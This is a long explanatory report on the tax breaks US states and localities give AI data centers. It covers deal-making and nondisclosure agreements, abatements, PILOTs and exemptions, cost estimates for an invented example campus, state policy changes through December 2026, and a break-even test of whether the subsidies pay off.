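# What local governments get in exchange for subsidizing AI data centers

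## How an AI data center deal is made

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computers that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. A large one can need hundreds of acres, as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and permission from several public bodies. States, counties and cities across the United States compete to host these projects, mainly by offering tax breaks. About three dozen states exempt data centers from sales tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*, and many counties and cities also give up part of their property tax. In return, these governments expect construction work, some permanent jobs, and whatever tax revenue the deal leaves in place. Whether the exchange is good depends on terms that a small number of people negotiate over a year or two, often in private.

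### What stands on the site

A data center looks like a warehouse from outside and holds rows of server racks, tall cabinets packed with chips. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, describes an industry-standard rack, Nvidia's NVL72. It is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much power as an ordinary data center rack uses, and it produces too much heat for fans to remove. Instead, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers outside the building release the heat. The campus also needs a substation, high-voltage lines, diesel generators for outages, fences and guards.

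*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital cost of a US site at $4.5 million per NVL72 rack. The rack itself accounts for $3 million of that, or 67%. Electrical systems take 12%, cooling 8%, the building 5% and the land 3%. Owners replace the equipment every three to five years, according to Bloomberg Government, while the buildings last much longer. Most of the taxable value on the site is therefore equipment that ages fast and that the company buys repeatedly, so a tax rule about equipment can matter more to a host government than any rule about buildings.

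*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, explains that the owner of a colocation data center supplies the building, power, cooling and security, and rents space to companies that bring their own computers, often twenty tenants or more. Many data centers are near cities because some customers need their data back within milliseconds. Training an AI model doesn't require such fast responses, so rural counties with spare power now have a chance at these projects. AI campuses are also much bigger. Most existing data centers draw less than 100 megawatts (MW), while new requests for grid connections generally exceed that, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The customer is often a single hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft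 that runs very large data centers for its own cloud and AI work. A county that hosts such a campus depends on one company's plans, while a colocation site would spread that risk over many tenants.

### The example campus

Real deals differ too much for their numbers to be compared easily, so the calculations from here on use one invented project, the example campus. It has a total load of 500 MW, of which 400 MW goes to computing and the rest to cooling and other overhead. Its buildings and plant cost $5 billion. Its servers cost $15 billion, and the owner replaces them every five years. The campus has 150 permanent jobs. The local sales tax is 6%, and the yearly property tax is 1%.

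The example's costs are roughly in line with published figures, though its server cost is on the high side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other costs per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, or $12 billion and $5.6 billion for 400 MW. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes $10 million per MW, or about $4 billion to construct a 400 MW site, so the example's invented $5 billion falls between the two estimates. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a total of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $14 billion to $24 billion for 400 MW, a range that includes the example's $20 billion. But servers make up 75% of the example's total, compared with 67% or 68% in the published breakdowns. Using Epoch AI's hardware estimate would reduce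 every result that depends on the price of servers by a fifth.

The five-year replacement cycle is also a choice, and the results are sensitive to it. In Epoch AI's cost model of a site with one gigawatt of computing, the yearly cost is about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three.

Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, estimates that the most automated campuses need 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW, or 125 to 200 for a 500 MW campus. Meta's $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will employ roughly 300 people. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), written by a senior vice president at the cloud company Oracle, describes more than a thousand workers per site as operations begin and grow. A campus can take five years or more to build out, according to JLARC, so construction crews and operators share the site for a long time, which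 may explain part of the gap.

### Who decides

The state legislature writes the sales tax exemption and sets the threshold to qualify, and an agency then approves projects one by one. In Ohio, Bloomberg Government reports, a company must invest at least $100 million over three years and keep a yearly payroll of $1.5 million at the site. The company negotiates privately with JobsOhio, the state's economic development agency, which recommends a deal to the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, a five-member appointed board. The terms become public when they reach the board, which can also vote to waive the county's sales tax.

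Counties, cities and school districts all get revenue from property taxes, and the government that grants an abatement may not be the one that loses the most. A city's abatement can reduce revenue for the schools and the fire district as well as for the city. Counties and cities also control zoning, which determines whether a data center can be built on a given site, and a local utility usually supplies the water.

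Local governments have little control over the electricity agreement. The company signs a contract with the power utility, which a state commission regulates. In Louisiana, the elected five-member Public Service Commission must approve the energy agreement before a large project can connect to the grid, according to Type Investigations (2026). The commission then decides how much of the cost other customers pay, and the local government that zoned the land has no vote.

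The company's side of a deal has four roles. A developer finds the land and power and gets the permits, a landlord owns the buildings, a tenant leases them and installs the servers, and an AI company uses the chips. One firm can fill all four, as Meta can when it builds for its own models. At Abilene, Texas, the developer is Crusoe and the user is OpenAI. Outsiders often can't be sure who is using the chips in a finished building, and Epoch AI says this is true of its own database work. Officials may not know either, and the paperwork may name an unfamiliar affiliate. Amazon signed for its Ohio exemption through Vadata, Meta through Sidecat LLC and Google through Montauk Innovations LLC. Any promise a town gets in a contract binds the company that signs it, which may be a developer who is gone by the time the servers arrive.

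### From code name to construction

A deal usually starts in a local economic development office while the developer is still comparing sites. The developer asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids them to talk about the project, and the project gets a code name. Land purchases, rezoning, a vote on tax incentives, a power contract and permits follow, in an order that varies. JLARC found that one building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak.

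Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the dates for one such deal in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Members of the state's economic development agency signed NDAs with Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, in December 2024. The members of the state-created local board that negotiated the deal signed in January 2026. At least five state senators and the parish assessor also signed NDAs on the project, which was called "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Residents heard rumors in late 2025 but got no answers. At a public meeting on April 23, board members voted for the deal after barely discussing it. Louisiana officials announced the project in May, seventeen months after the first NDAs, and residents got a town hall in June. By August, earthmovers were clearing ground for a $3.6 billion campus that will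 draw 300 MW in its first phase.

Rosemount, Minnesota, rezoned land for Meta's "Project Bigfoot" and approved the development plan without telling the public that the project was a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

### Why the talks are secret, and whether they need to be

Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed. In Louisiana, Type Investigations counted at least 50 officials who had signed one with the state's development agency since early 2024, while no elected official had signed one during the previous governor's last four years.

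Developers and state officials give several reasons for nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), an industry consultant says that secrecy keeps competing towns from learning which properties a developer wants, and that tenants' names, financing and some designs are sensitive. Louisiana's development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, says a company does not want one state to know what another is offering. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, cites securities law, because news of a campus can move a listed company's share price and an NDA warns officials not to trade on it.

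Cummins's reason is fair for the months before an announcement, but it does not explain why officials and the company still declined to release the environmental study at the June town hall in Boyce. Bourgeois's reason explains only why the company wants secrecy. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, argues that secrecy makes officials bid against each other without being able to compare offers. He traces the practice to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, when every competing city and state had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

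Deals also go ahead without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, refused to use them for a $10 billion data center and posted the signed contract, land appraisals, and water and power agreements on its website. Chaska, Minnesota, declined to sign one, but the developer, CloudHQ, kept negotiating and has preliminary approval for 1.5 million square feet. Officials who refuse may learn less at the start, since some developers will not name the end user without an NDA, but these cases cast doubt on the idea that refusing ends the project.

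Three of the largest builders pledged in 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments, Microsoft in March, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. Saxena notes that the pledges do not always cover partners and contractors, and an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Legislation has moved more slowly. A proposed ban failed on a 32–32 tie in the Minnesota Senate in 2025. Pennsylvania's governor barred NDAs on data center projects at agencies he oversees. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that one bill against NDAs had passed the state House by August 2026 but had not received a Senate vote.

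Signed deals can also be hard to find. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, searched for community benefits agreements, which are binding contracts in which a developer promises payments or conduct to the host community. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements and Why It Matters* describes the search. Staff found one executed agreement posted under that name, from Lancaster, Pennsylvania. For the others, they looked for hints in blog posts and local news, then sought the contract itself, sometimes through a public records request. The group's later report, *Before Breaking Ground*, compares ten agreements, most of which are harder to find because they have titles such as "development agreement". The first account says some agreements took a formal records request, while the second says nine did. Some contracts also build in delay. DeKalb,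 Illinois, must let the developer review any records request first, and redact or refuse material.

### Where the public can still say no

Zoning gives a local government its earliest and strongest leverage. If the local code allows data centers "by right", staff can approve one without a hearing. Many places are switching to requiring a rezoning or a special permit, which means a council or planning commission has to hear the public first. Of the 42 local measures the Federation reviewed, 33 date from 2026. The 42 include 14 moratoria, which suspend approvals while officials write rules, and 23 zoning ordinances.

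Voters sometimes decide directly. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers, with 86% in favor. Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring voters' approval before the city can offer a data center any tax incentive. But courts can block such votes. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a referendum on Frederick County's 2,614-acre data center zone, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum and that the question was also unclear. Lordstown, Ohio, replaced its data center ban with a six-month moratorium when a developer sued to make the village consider its project.

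The incentive vote, the comment period on environmental permits and the utility commission's hearing often come after the company has chosen its site. Garofalo argues that nothing is left to negotiate by the time of the announcement. Bourgeois replies that a community that does not want data centers should zone against them in advance. That is a lot to expect of a town that has never heard of hyperscalers, but it is good advice for other towns. Local officials interviewed by the Federation similarly say that communities should decide whether, where and on what conditions to allow data centers before a developer arrives.

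### Five ways to forgive a tax

A sales-tax exemption, usually set by state law, frees a data center's purchases from sales tax and from use tax, the equivalent tax on goods bought out of state. Virginia's exemption covers servers, network gear, cooling equipment and generators, and it extends to tenants such as colocation customers. At the example campus, an exemption would apply to the initial $15 billion of servers and to their replacements every five years until it expires. Amazon's exemption in Ohio could last through 2055.

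The other four instruments apply to property tax, and we can compare them using the example campus's tax bill. Under the ordinary rules, the owner owes 1% a year on $5 billion of buildings and plant, or $50 million. An abatement is an agreement to forgive part or all of that tax for a set number of years. With a 75% abatement, the owner pays $12.5 million a year until the term ends, then the full amount. Texas law limits abatements to ten years. Marysville, Ohio, granted a 100% abatement for fifteen years on each new building.

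A PILOT, or payment in lieu of taxes, replaces the tax with a negotiated sum. The owner of the example campus might owe no property tax but pay the same $12.5 million under a contract. The contract sets the amount and how it is divided among schools, county and city. Governments often combine the two instruments. In Festus, Missouri, the developer pays no tax on equipment for five years, then a PILOT of 5% for ten years and 25% for ten more.

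With a rebate, the owner pays the whole $50 million and the government sends $37.5 million back. The net cost is the same, but the government holds the money first and can keep it if the company falls short of its commitments. El Paso, Texas, rebates 80% of a data center's city property tax and reduces the rebate if the company misses its goal of 50 jobs. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, rebates 70% over twenty years.

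In the last arrangement, the city owns the equipment. Under Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes, a city issues bonds, takes title to the company's equipment and leases it back to the company. The equipment is exempt from property tax because the city owns it. Warrenton, a city of 8,429 people at the 2020 census, will issue $85 billion of such bonds for one project. The company's lease payments, not the city's taxes, repay bonds of this kind, and often the company itself buys them. The developer will make payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs) worth 25% of the ordinary tax to most local bodies for fifteen years, which could be extended to twenty. The fire and ambulance districts can claim the full amount under state law.

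## Adding up what the public gives

The cost of all five instruments to the public is forgone revenue, the tax that would have been due under the ordinary rules but that the government does not collect. Because the government doesn't pay this money out, it seldom appears in a budget as spending, and the officials who approve it may vote only on a percentage and a number of years. Calculating the cost in dollars requires the value of the taxed property, the tax rate, the share of the tax the government forgives and the number of times the tax would have come due.

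### Pricing the example campus

The example campus opens with $15 billion of servers. At a 6% sales tax, an exemption saves the owner $900 million on that first purchase, or $6 million for each of the 150 permanent jobs. Five years later the owner replaces the servers and, if prices hold, saves $900 million again. The length of the exemption therefore matters as much as the tax rate. Texas exempts its largest projects for twenty years, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that favors low taxes. In that time the campus would buy servers four times.

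Suppose the county also grants a 75% abatement on the buildings and plant for ten years, worth $37.5 million a year.

| | Calculation | First ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption | 6% of $15 billion, every five years | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Abatement | 75% of $50 million a year, for ten years | $375 million | $375 million |
| Total | | $2.175 billion | $3.975 billion |
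| Per permanent job | Total divided by 150 | $14.5 million | $26.5 million |

Over twenty years the sales-tax exemption costs almost ten times as much as the abatement, although the abatement is the part a county board debates and votes on. Discounting at 5% a year reduces the $3.6 billion to about $2.6 billion, because savings far in the future are worth less than savings now. If the owner kept each set of servers for seven years, it would buy only three sets, and the undiscounted cost would fall to $2.7 billion.

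The table leaves out some items that a real package may include, such as the cooling equipment and generators that Virginia exempts. Texas exempts electricity. A 500 MW campus running all year uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours, so at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 6% tax would bring in about $16 million a year. Some states also levy property tax on equipment. If the taxable value of the servers fell by a fifth of their price each year, that value would average $9 billion, and a 75% abatement would cost another $67.5 million a year.

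### The official figures

Virginia has some of the best records because every operator that claims the state's exemption must report its purchases and savings each year. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the operators' savings at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. Operators had reported $673.5 million for fiscal 2022. The savings, which include the local and regional shares of the tax as well as the state's, come to just under 6% of exempt purchases, close to the rate at the example campus. The department warns that neither it nor the state's economic development agency validated the operators' figures.

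The 2025 savings work out to about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs at the reporting companies. The example campus would save an average of $1.2 million per job per year, nearly six times as much. The Virginia total covers many older and smaller sites, which probably have more staff relative to their equipment, so the statewide average is a poor guide for a county negotiating over an AI campus.

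Other figures for Virginia are lower because they cover less. The state's audited financial report for 2024 gives $732.8 million, which covers only state tax, according to LeRoy and Tarczynska's *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (2025). Their report was written for Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to cancel these exemptions. The legislature's auditors at JLARC estimated a total of $928.6 million for fiscal 2023, of which $683 million was the state's, so about a quarter of the loss fell on local and regional budgets. During the 2026 budget dispute, Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026) gave a figure of $1.6 billion for 2025. Figures for different states or years are comparable only if they cover the same things.

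When a state certifies a data center, the exemption typically covers the local sales tax too, so a county can lose revenue without granting anything. If local and regional governments bore the same share as in Virginia in 2023, they would lose about $240 million of the $900 million that the example campus saves at each purchase. LeRoy and Tarczynska found that only Georgia, Tennessee and Washington State systematically publish the split between state and local losses. In an early estimate for fiscal 2025, local governments accounted for $136 million of Georgia's $296 million loss.

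The Texas Tribune reports that Texas's exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. Illinois's exemption cost $10 million in 2020 and $371 million in 2023, and has recently reached $1 billion a year. The cost of Minnesota's exemption has grown much less. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation Minnesota Data Center Equipment Exemption*, put it at between $85 million and $102 million every year from 2015 to 2023. Their figure for 2024 is $69 million, but it may rise because many Minnesota companies pay the tax first and claim a refund later.

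### Why the forecasts failed

State forecasts of data center tax breaks have been off by large multiples. In one of the largest corrections, Georgia's budget office raised its fiscal 2026 estimate by 664% within eight months, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

| State and period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
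|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2022 | $81 million | $411 million |
| Georgia, fiscal 2025 | $296 million | More than $1 billion |
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion |
| Texas, fiscal 2025 | $130 million | $1 billion |
| Texas, two-year budget for 2027–28 | $180 million | More than $3 billion |

Part of Virginia's jump came from a change of method. The forecasts for Texas and Georgia missed mostly because of unexpected growth, which directly raised the cost of the exemptions because of how they were designed. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that capped a facility's or company's savings, or the program's annual cost. Approval is also nearly automatic, because legislators set the entry thresholds when data centers were small. Texas requires an investment of $200 million, a hundredth of what the example campus costs.

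Bigger purchases then raised the cost of each approval. Virginia's report shows that the number of operators reporting savings rose by 17% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 48 to 56, while total savings rose by 50%, so the average saving per operator went from $27 million to $35 million. AI chips cost more than the ordinary processors legislators had in mind, and a campus holds far more of them.

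A forecast based on newly announced projects will also miss the tax lost when existing data centers replace their equipment. A data center worth $5 billion could spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment, according to a Tax Foundation analysis that Hong (2026) cites in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*. Long exemptions add to the missed cost because sites approved in earlier years keep buying tax-free, and in six states the exemption never ends. A legislature that discovers its error can stop approving new sites, but it will keep losing revenue from the old ones unless it breaks its earlier agreements.

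The current forecasts may also be too low. The Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, expects the exemption to cost nearly $1.8 billion in fiscal 2030. Two campuses like the example would save $1.88 billion at the state's 6.25% tax rate if they bought their servers in the same year. Texas has at least 142 data centers under construction. Most will be much smaller than the example, but a few large ones could push the cost past the forecast.

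### What states disclose, and what they must

In a 2026 study, Good Jobs First found 14 states that do not disclose what they lose to data center tax breaks. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists them: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Georgia, Texas and Virginia each reported losing at least $1 billion a year. Illinois isn't among the 14, but its annual program report has stopped giving a yearly loss. The number of exempt projects there rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

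States don't disclose the cost of these subsidies for several reasons. Some agencies never collect the data, some have no duty to publish it, and in some states tax-privacy law forbids publishing it. Indiana's legislative analysts declined to publish a total in 2024 because so few companies had claimed the exemption that a total would have breached their confidentiality. Confidentiality is a fair reason to keep a company's tax return private, but a weaker reason to withhold the cost of a deal the state made with that company, and the largest recipients are among the world's most valuable firms.

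Good Jobs First argues that most of the 14 are breaking an accounting rule. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets standards for state and local governments, issued Statement No. 77 in 2015. It requires governments that follow the board's standards to disclose, in a note to their annual financial report, the revenue they lose through tax abatements. The rule defines an abatement as an agreement in which a government promises to forgo tax and a company promises something in return, such as investment or jobs. Most data center exemptions fit that definition because the company has to apply and commit to investing or hiring. The rule also covers counties and cities, so a resident who can't get an answer from the state can look for the note in the county's report.

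A published total doesn't show who got the money or whether they met the conditions for it. The Texas comptroller's office refused to tell The Texas Tribune how much each facility saved, citing a law that protects competitive business information. Virginia law bars its agencies from publishing anything that could identify a company. *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* (Cobler, 2026) reported that Texas had audited 20 of its 138 qualifying data centers and found six out of compliance. That 30% rate may not hold for the 118 unaudited sites, because the sample is small and auditors may have picked doubtful cases.

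### Saline Township's fifty percent

Uncapped promises go wrong locally too. Officials in Saline Township, a rural part of Washtenaw County, Michigan, resisted a data center that Related Digital wanted to build, and the developer sued. The township had set aside no land for industry, which its outside counsel, David Landry, described as exclusionary zoning, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). The two sides settled quickly in 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the township had to approve the project and its tax certificate, and that the developer pledged $10 million, protection for local water and a fund for decommissioning the site.

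The certificate halves the property tax for twelve years. The project's stated value rose from $4.8 billion at the time of the settlement to $43 billion by July 2026, when the tenant was Oracle, whose customer is OpenAI. Bridge Michigan reported that the property tax on a $43 billion project would average $294 million a year, so the township's 50% abatement would be worth $147 million a year, or $1.76 billion over the term. The developer's $10 million pledge is less than one month of the abatement. *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) calls the abatement apparently the largest local one in the state's history.

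On July 14 the board approved the 50% cut but limited it to the original $4.8 billion of value, which reduced the break to under $20 million a year. It also added a clawback in case the company abandoned the project or closed it early. The township's attorney then warned that the limit violated the settlement and could expose the township to damages. Three days after the first vote, the board voted 5 to 0 to remove the limit, Planet Detroit (2026) reported.

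A dollar limit in the 2025 settlement would have avoided this. Officials agreed to forgive a percentage of an unknown sum, and the company's later spending determined the amount. Much of the forgiven money wasn't the township's. Of the $147 million that Oracle would still pay each year, township documents assigned $105 million to state and local education and $27 million to the county. The forgiven half would presumably have been divided in similar proportions.

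In Michigan, a data center that claims the state's sales- and use-tax exemption can't also take a local property-tax break unless the local government approves it by resolution, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption*. The settlement committed Saline Township to that approval before anyone knew the final value. If servers make up two-thirds of the $43 billion, the state would also forgo $1.7 billion from its 6% tax on the first set, about as much as the whole twelve-year local break.

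The State Tax Commission must approve the certificate before it takes effect. An attorney, Ellis Boal, has asked the commission to refuse. He argues that the township skipped a required public hearing when it created the industrial district that the certificate depends on. The published minutes record a hearing, but Boal says a video of the meeting shows none, according to WEMU's *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (2026).

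### Is an exemption a subsidy?

All the sales-tax figures above assume that a data center would ordinarily pay the tax. Walczak disputes this, arguing that a retail sales tax should fall once, on the final consumer. If a state taxes the equipment a business uses to make a product, the tax becomes part of the product's price, and the customer pays sales tax on top of it. Economists call this pyramiding. A grocery chain, for instance, uses cloud computing to set prices, track stock and run its tills, and its suppliers use it too. A tax on servers would raise grocery prices a little at each step, even in states that exempt groceries from sales tax.

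States already follow this principle for factories. Of the 45 states with a general sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing equipment without requiring an agreement with the buyer. Only New York and West Virginia do the same for every data center. Texas forgoes about $11.5 billion a year on property used in manufacturing, several times the cost of its data center exemption, and nobody proposes to repeal that. According to Walczak, the difference arose because definitions of "machinery" did not fit servers. When Virginia began losing projects to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s, it offered an exemption as an incentive, with investment and job targets attached, and other states copied this approach. In his view, data centers now get slightly worse treatment than factories, and the paperwork makes ordinary tax treatment look like a favor.

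He adds that a sales tax would hit data centers unusually hard because their equipment wears out quickly. In a model he built for the Tax Foundation, a data center with $1 billion of investment and $33 million of yearly profit would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and then $9.7 million a year on average, or 29% of its profit. The 29% depends heavily on the assumed profit, which is only 3.3% of the investment. If profit were 10% of the investment, the same tax would take about 10% of profit.

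Good Jobs First starts from existing law. It treats data center companies as the end users of their servers, who would normally owe sales tax on them, and the exemption as a departure from that rule. Sales taxes do fall on many business purchases, as Walczak acknowledges, so a company can't claim an exemption just because economists would prefer a different tax. Texas also exempts servers bought for a large single-tenant data center but taxes the same servers when a colocation tenant buys them. Walczak sees this as another unfairness to fix, but an exemption that depends on the building's size and number of tenants is hard to call an ordinary tax rule.

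Exempting inputs from sales tax makes sense if the final product is taxed, but many states do not tax cloud services, and nobody pays sales tax on a free search engine. Walczak replies that unpriced services are only about 15% of the output, a figure he describes as imprecise, and that taxing servers to reach them would also tax the rest of the output. This answers the objection for the country as a whole, but less so for the host state, because sales tax usually goes to the state where the customer is. Virginia would collect the same tax from Virginian shoppers if the servers stood in Ohio, so hosting them brings it no extra sales tax on what they produce.

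The public cost of the example campus depends on the baseline. If the ordinary rule is the statutory sales tax, the first ten years of the package cost $2.175 billion. If the ordinary rule is to treat a data center like a factory, the exemption costs nothing and only the $375 million abatement remains, or $2.5 million per job. The baseline also affects what officials can reasonably demand. States ask nothing in return for exempting factory machinery, but they can ask for jobs, disclosure or repayment if the data center exemption is their half of a bargain. The companies that signed these agreements accepted the exemption on those terms. Exempting data centers by right, as Walczak recommends, would take away that bargaining power. It would probably also end the duty to report the cost, since Statement No. 77 covers only agreements.

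For a legislator deciding whether to keep an exemption, the theoretical status of the tax matters less than how much the state could collect without the exemption. That depends on how many projects would still come, and according to the Virginia report, the effective cost should exclude sites that the exemption attracted. A fair account would report the gross figure, label it as gross, and put the factory exemption beside it. This debate doesn't arise for property-tax abatements, because the ordinary rate is already set and the county's other property owners pay it.

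### Where state law stands in December 2026

Virginia's regular legislative session ended without a state budget because Senate Democrats wanted to end the data center exemption before its scheduled expiry in 2035 and House Democrats wanted to keep it. The compromise, which Governor Abigail Spanberger signed on June 30, keeps the exemption and adds a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use. The tax runs from July 2026 through June 2028 (Holland & Knight, 2026). It covers power from a utility and qualifying power that a company generates for itself (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026).

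The example campus would pay up to $48 million a year under this tax, while its exemption would be worth an average of $180 million a year. The state caps collections at $600 million a year and refunds any excess in proportion to what each company paid (Cardinal News, 2026), but it does not cap the exemption. About twelve such campuses would reach the cap on collections, and any further growth in the industry would lower the effective rate. Andrews (2026) reported in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* that a legislative subcommittee must now review the exemption and that senators have vowed to keep pressing for repeal.

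Ohio and Arizona stopped granting new exemptions but left existing ones in place. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine told the chair of the Tax Credit Authority on May 27 not to consider new requests until a legislative committee has studied the industry. Lawmakers had complained that the exemptions totaled about $1.6 billion, nearly twelve times the first estimates. The last projects approved before the pause received a 50% exemption for ten years. On those terms the example campus would save $900 million, half of what it would save with a full exemption over the same period. Arizona's budget freezes its exemption for new sites through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*).

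Washington State went further and ended the exemption for replacement servers, even at sites whose owners had expected it to last until 2048. For the example campus, a rule like that would leave the first $900 million exempt and recover the other $2.7 billion over twenty years. Robinson (2026) reported in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption on new equipment too, which would require the legislature's approval. Walczak objects that such reversals will frighten investors in other industries. The risk is real, and it is a reason to write exemptions with shorter terms, so that a state can change course without breaking its word.

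Other states have changed less. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker announced a two-year suspension in February 2026, but Walczak's June survey still lists the exemption as available to companies that meet its conditions. Georgia's exemption runs to the end of 2031. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a suspension in 2024, and the legislature has since required companies to pay 10% of the ordinary sales tax on $15 million of equipment a year. At the example campus's 6% rate, that is $90,000 a year. Minnesota ended its exemption for electricity in July 2025 but kept the one for equipment, which runs through June 2042.

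Texas's exemption remains in force, and the legislature can't change it before its next session opens in January 2027. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, called the new cost estimates "unsustainable" and has said she may file a bill to repeal the exemption. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warns that repeal would endanger the state's lead in the industry. Lawmakers could instead narrow the list of exempt purchases, shorten the term or raise the job requirements. They will also have to decide whether sites that already qualify keep the exemption for their full term, which can last twenty years, or pay tax on their next set of servers.

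## Testing whether the project needs the subsidy

Forgiving $2.175 billion of the example campus's taxes over ten years benefits the public only if the campus would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the company would have built on the same site anyway, the public gives up the ordinary tax and gets nothing in return. Economists call the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy the but-for share. Nobody can observe it directly, because officials can't see what the same project would have done both with and without the tax break.

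### The break-even test

Let p be the but-for share, S the subsidy and B the value of hosting the project. B counts the tax the project would owe under the ordinary rules and any other gain to residents, less the public's costs for roads, water and power. With the subsidy, the project comes and the public keeps B − S. Without it, the project still comes with probability 1 − p, so the public can expect (1 − p)B. The gain from offering the subsidy is the difference:

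(B − S) − (1 − p)B = pB − S

The public gives up S on every project, but only a share p of the projects come because of the subsidy. If each of those brings a benefit B, the subsidy pays off only when pB is greater than S, or B is greater than S ÷ p.

Under the ordinary rules, the example campus would owe $1.8 billion in sales tax and $500 million in property tax over ten years, for a total of $2.3 billion. The rest of B has to come from something other than tax.

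| But-for share | Smallest B that justifies the package | Part that must come from something other than tax | The same, per permanent job per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21.75 billion | $19.45 billion | $13 million |
| 25% | $8.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.3 million |
| 75% | $2.9 billion | $600 million | $400,000 |

At 75%, the campus would have to bring residents $60 million a year on top of its taxes, and construction work and local purchases might provide that much. At 25%, it would have to bring $640 million a year. Wages can't provide that much, since the campus has only 150 permanent jobs and many of the workers would have found other work.

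For officials who care only about tax revenue, the break-even but-for share equals the share of the tax that the deal forgives. The whole package forgives 95% of ten years' tax, so it raises revenue only if the but-for share is above 95%. The abatement alone forgives $375 million of the $1 billion in property tax due over twenty years, so it breaks even at 37.5%, provided the campus stays open and keeps its taxable value.

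The estimated benefits should also exclude anything that would have happened on the land without the subsidy. In 2015 Switch, a Las Vegas data center company, told Michigan that its project near Grand Rapids would not go ahead without tax breaks. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, replied in the Upjohn Institute's *When are economic development incentives most likely to have the biggest payoff* that vacant buildings zoned for development help attract business even without incentives. He also doubted the value of extending the tax exemption to property that companies already had in the state. The "but-for" share, meaning the share of investment that would not have happened without the incentive, is close to zero for that property because it is already there.

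### What the estimates rest on

*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 US studies and concluded that typical incentives probably persuade between 2% and 25% of the firms that get them to choose the place offering the incentive. Bartik also said that many of the studies tend to overestimate this share. However, the estimates cover incentives for businesses of all kinds, and tax breaks for AI campuses are much larger per job than most, so the range may be too low for data centers.

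The highest estimate in the data center debate comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which estimated that up to 90% of the investment that used Virginia's exemption would not have come without it. JLARC calculated that the exemption was worth 21% of users' estimated operating costs over twenty years, then converted that percentage into a but-for share using a scale Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. The calculation leaves out power, land and fiber, and JLARC warned that a precise estimate was difficult. Its other evidence was mixed. Every company representative it interviewed said the exemption had decided the choice between sites with similar costs, but data centers that used the exemption accounted for only 72% of announced investment, so more than a quarter apparently came without it.

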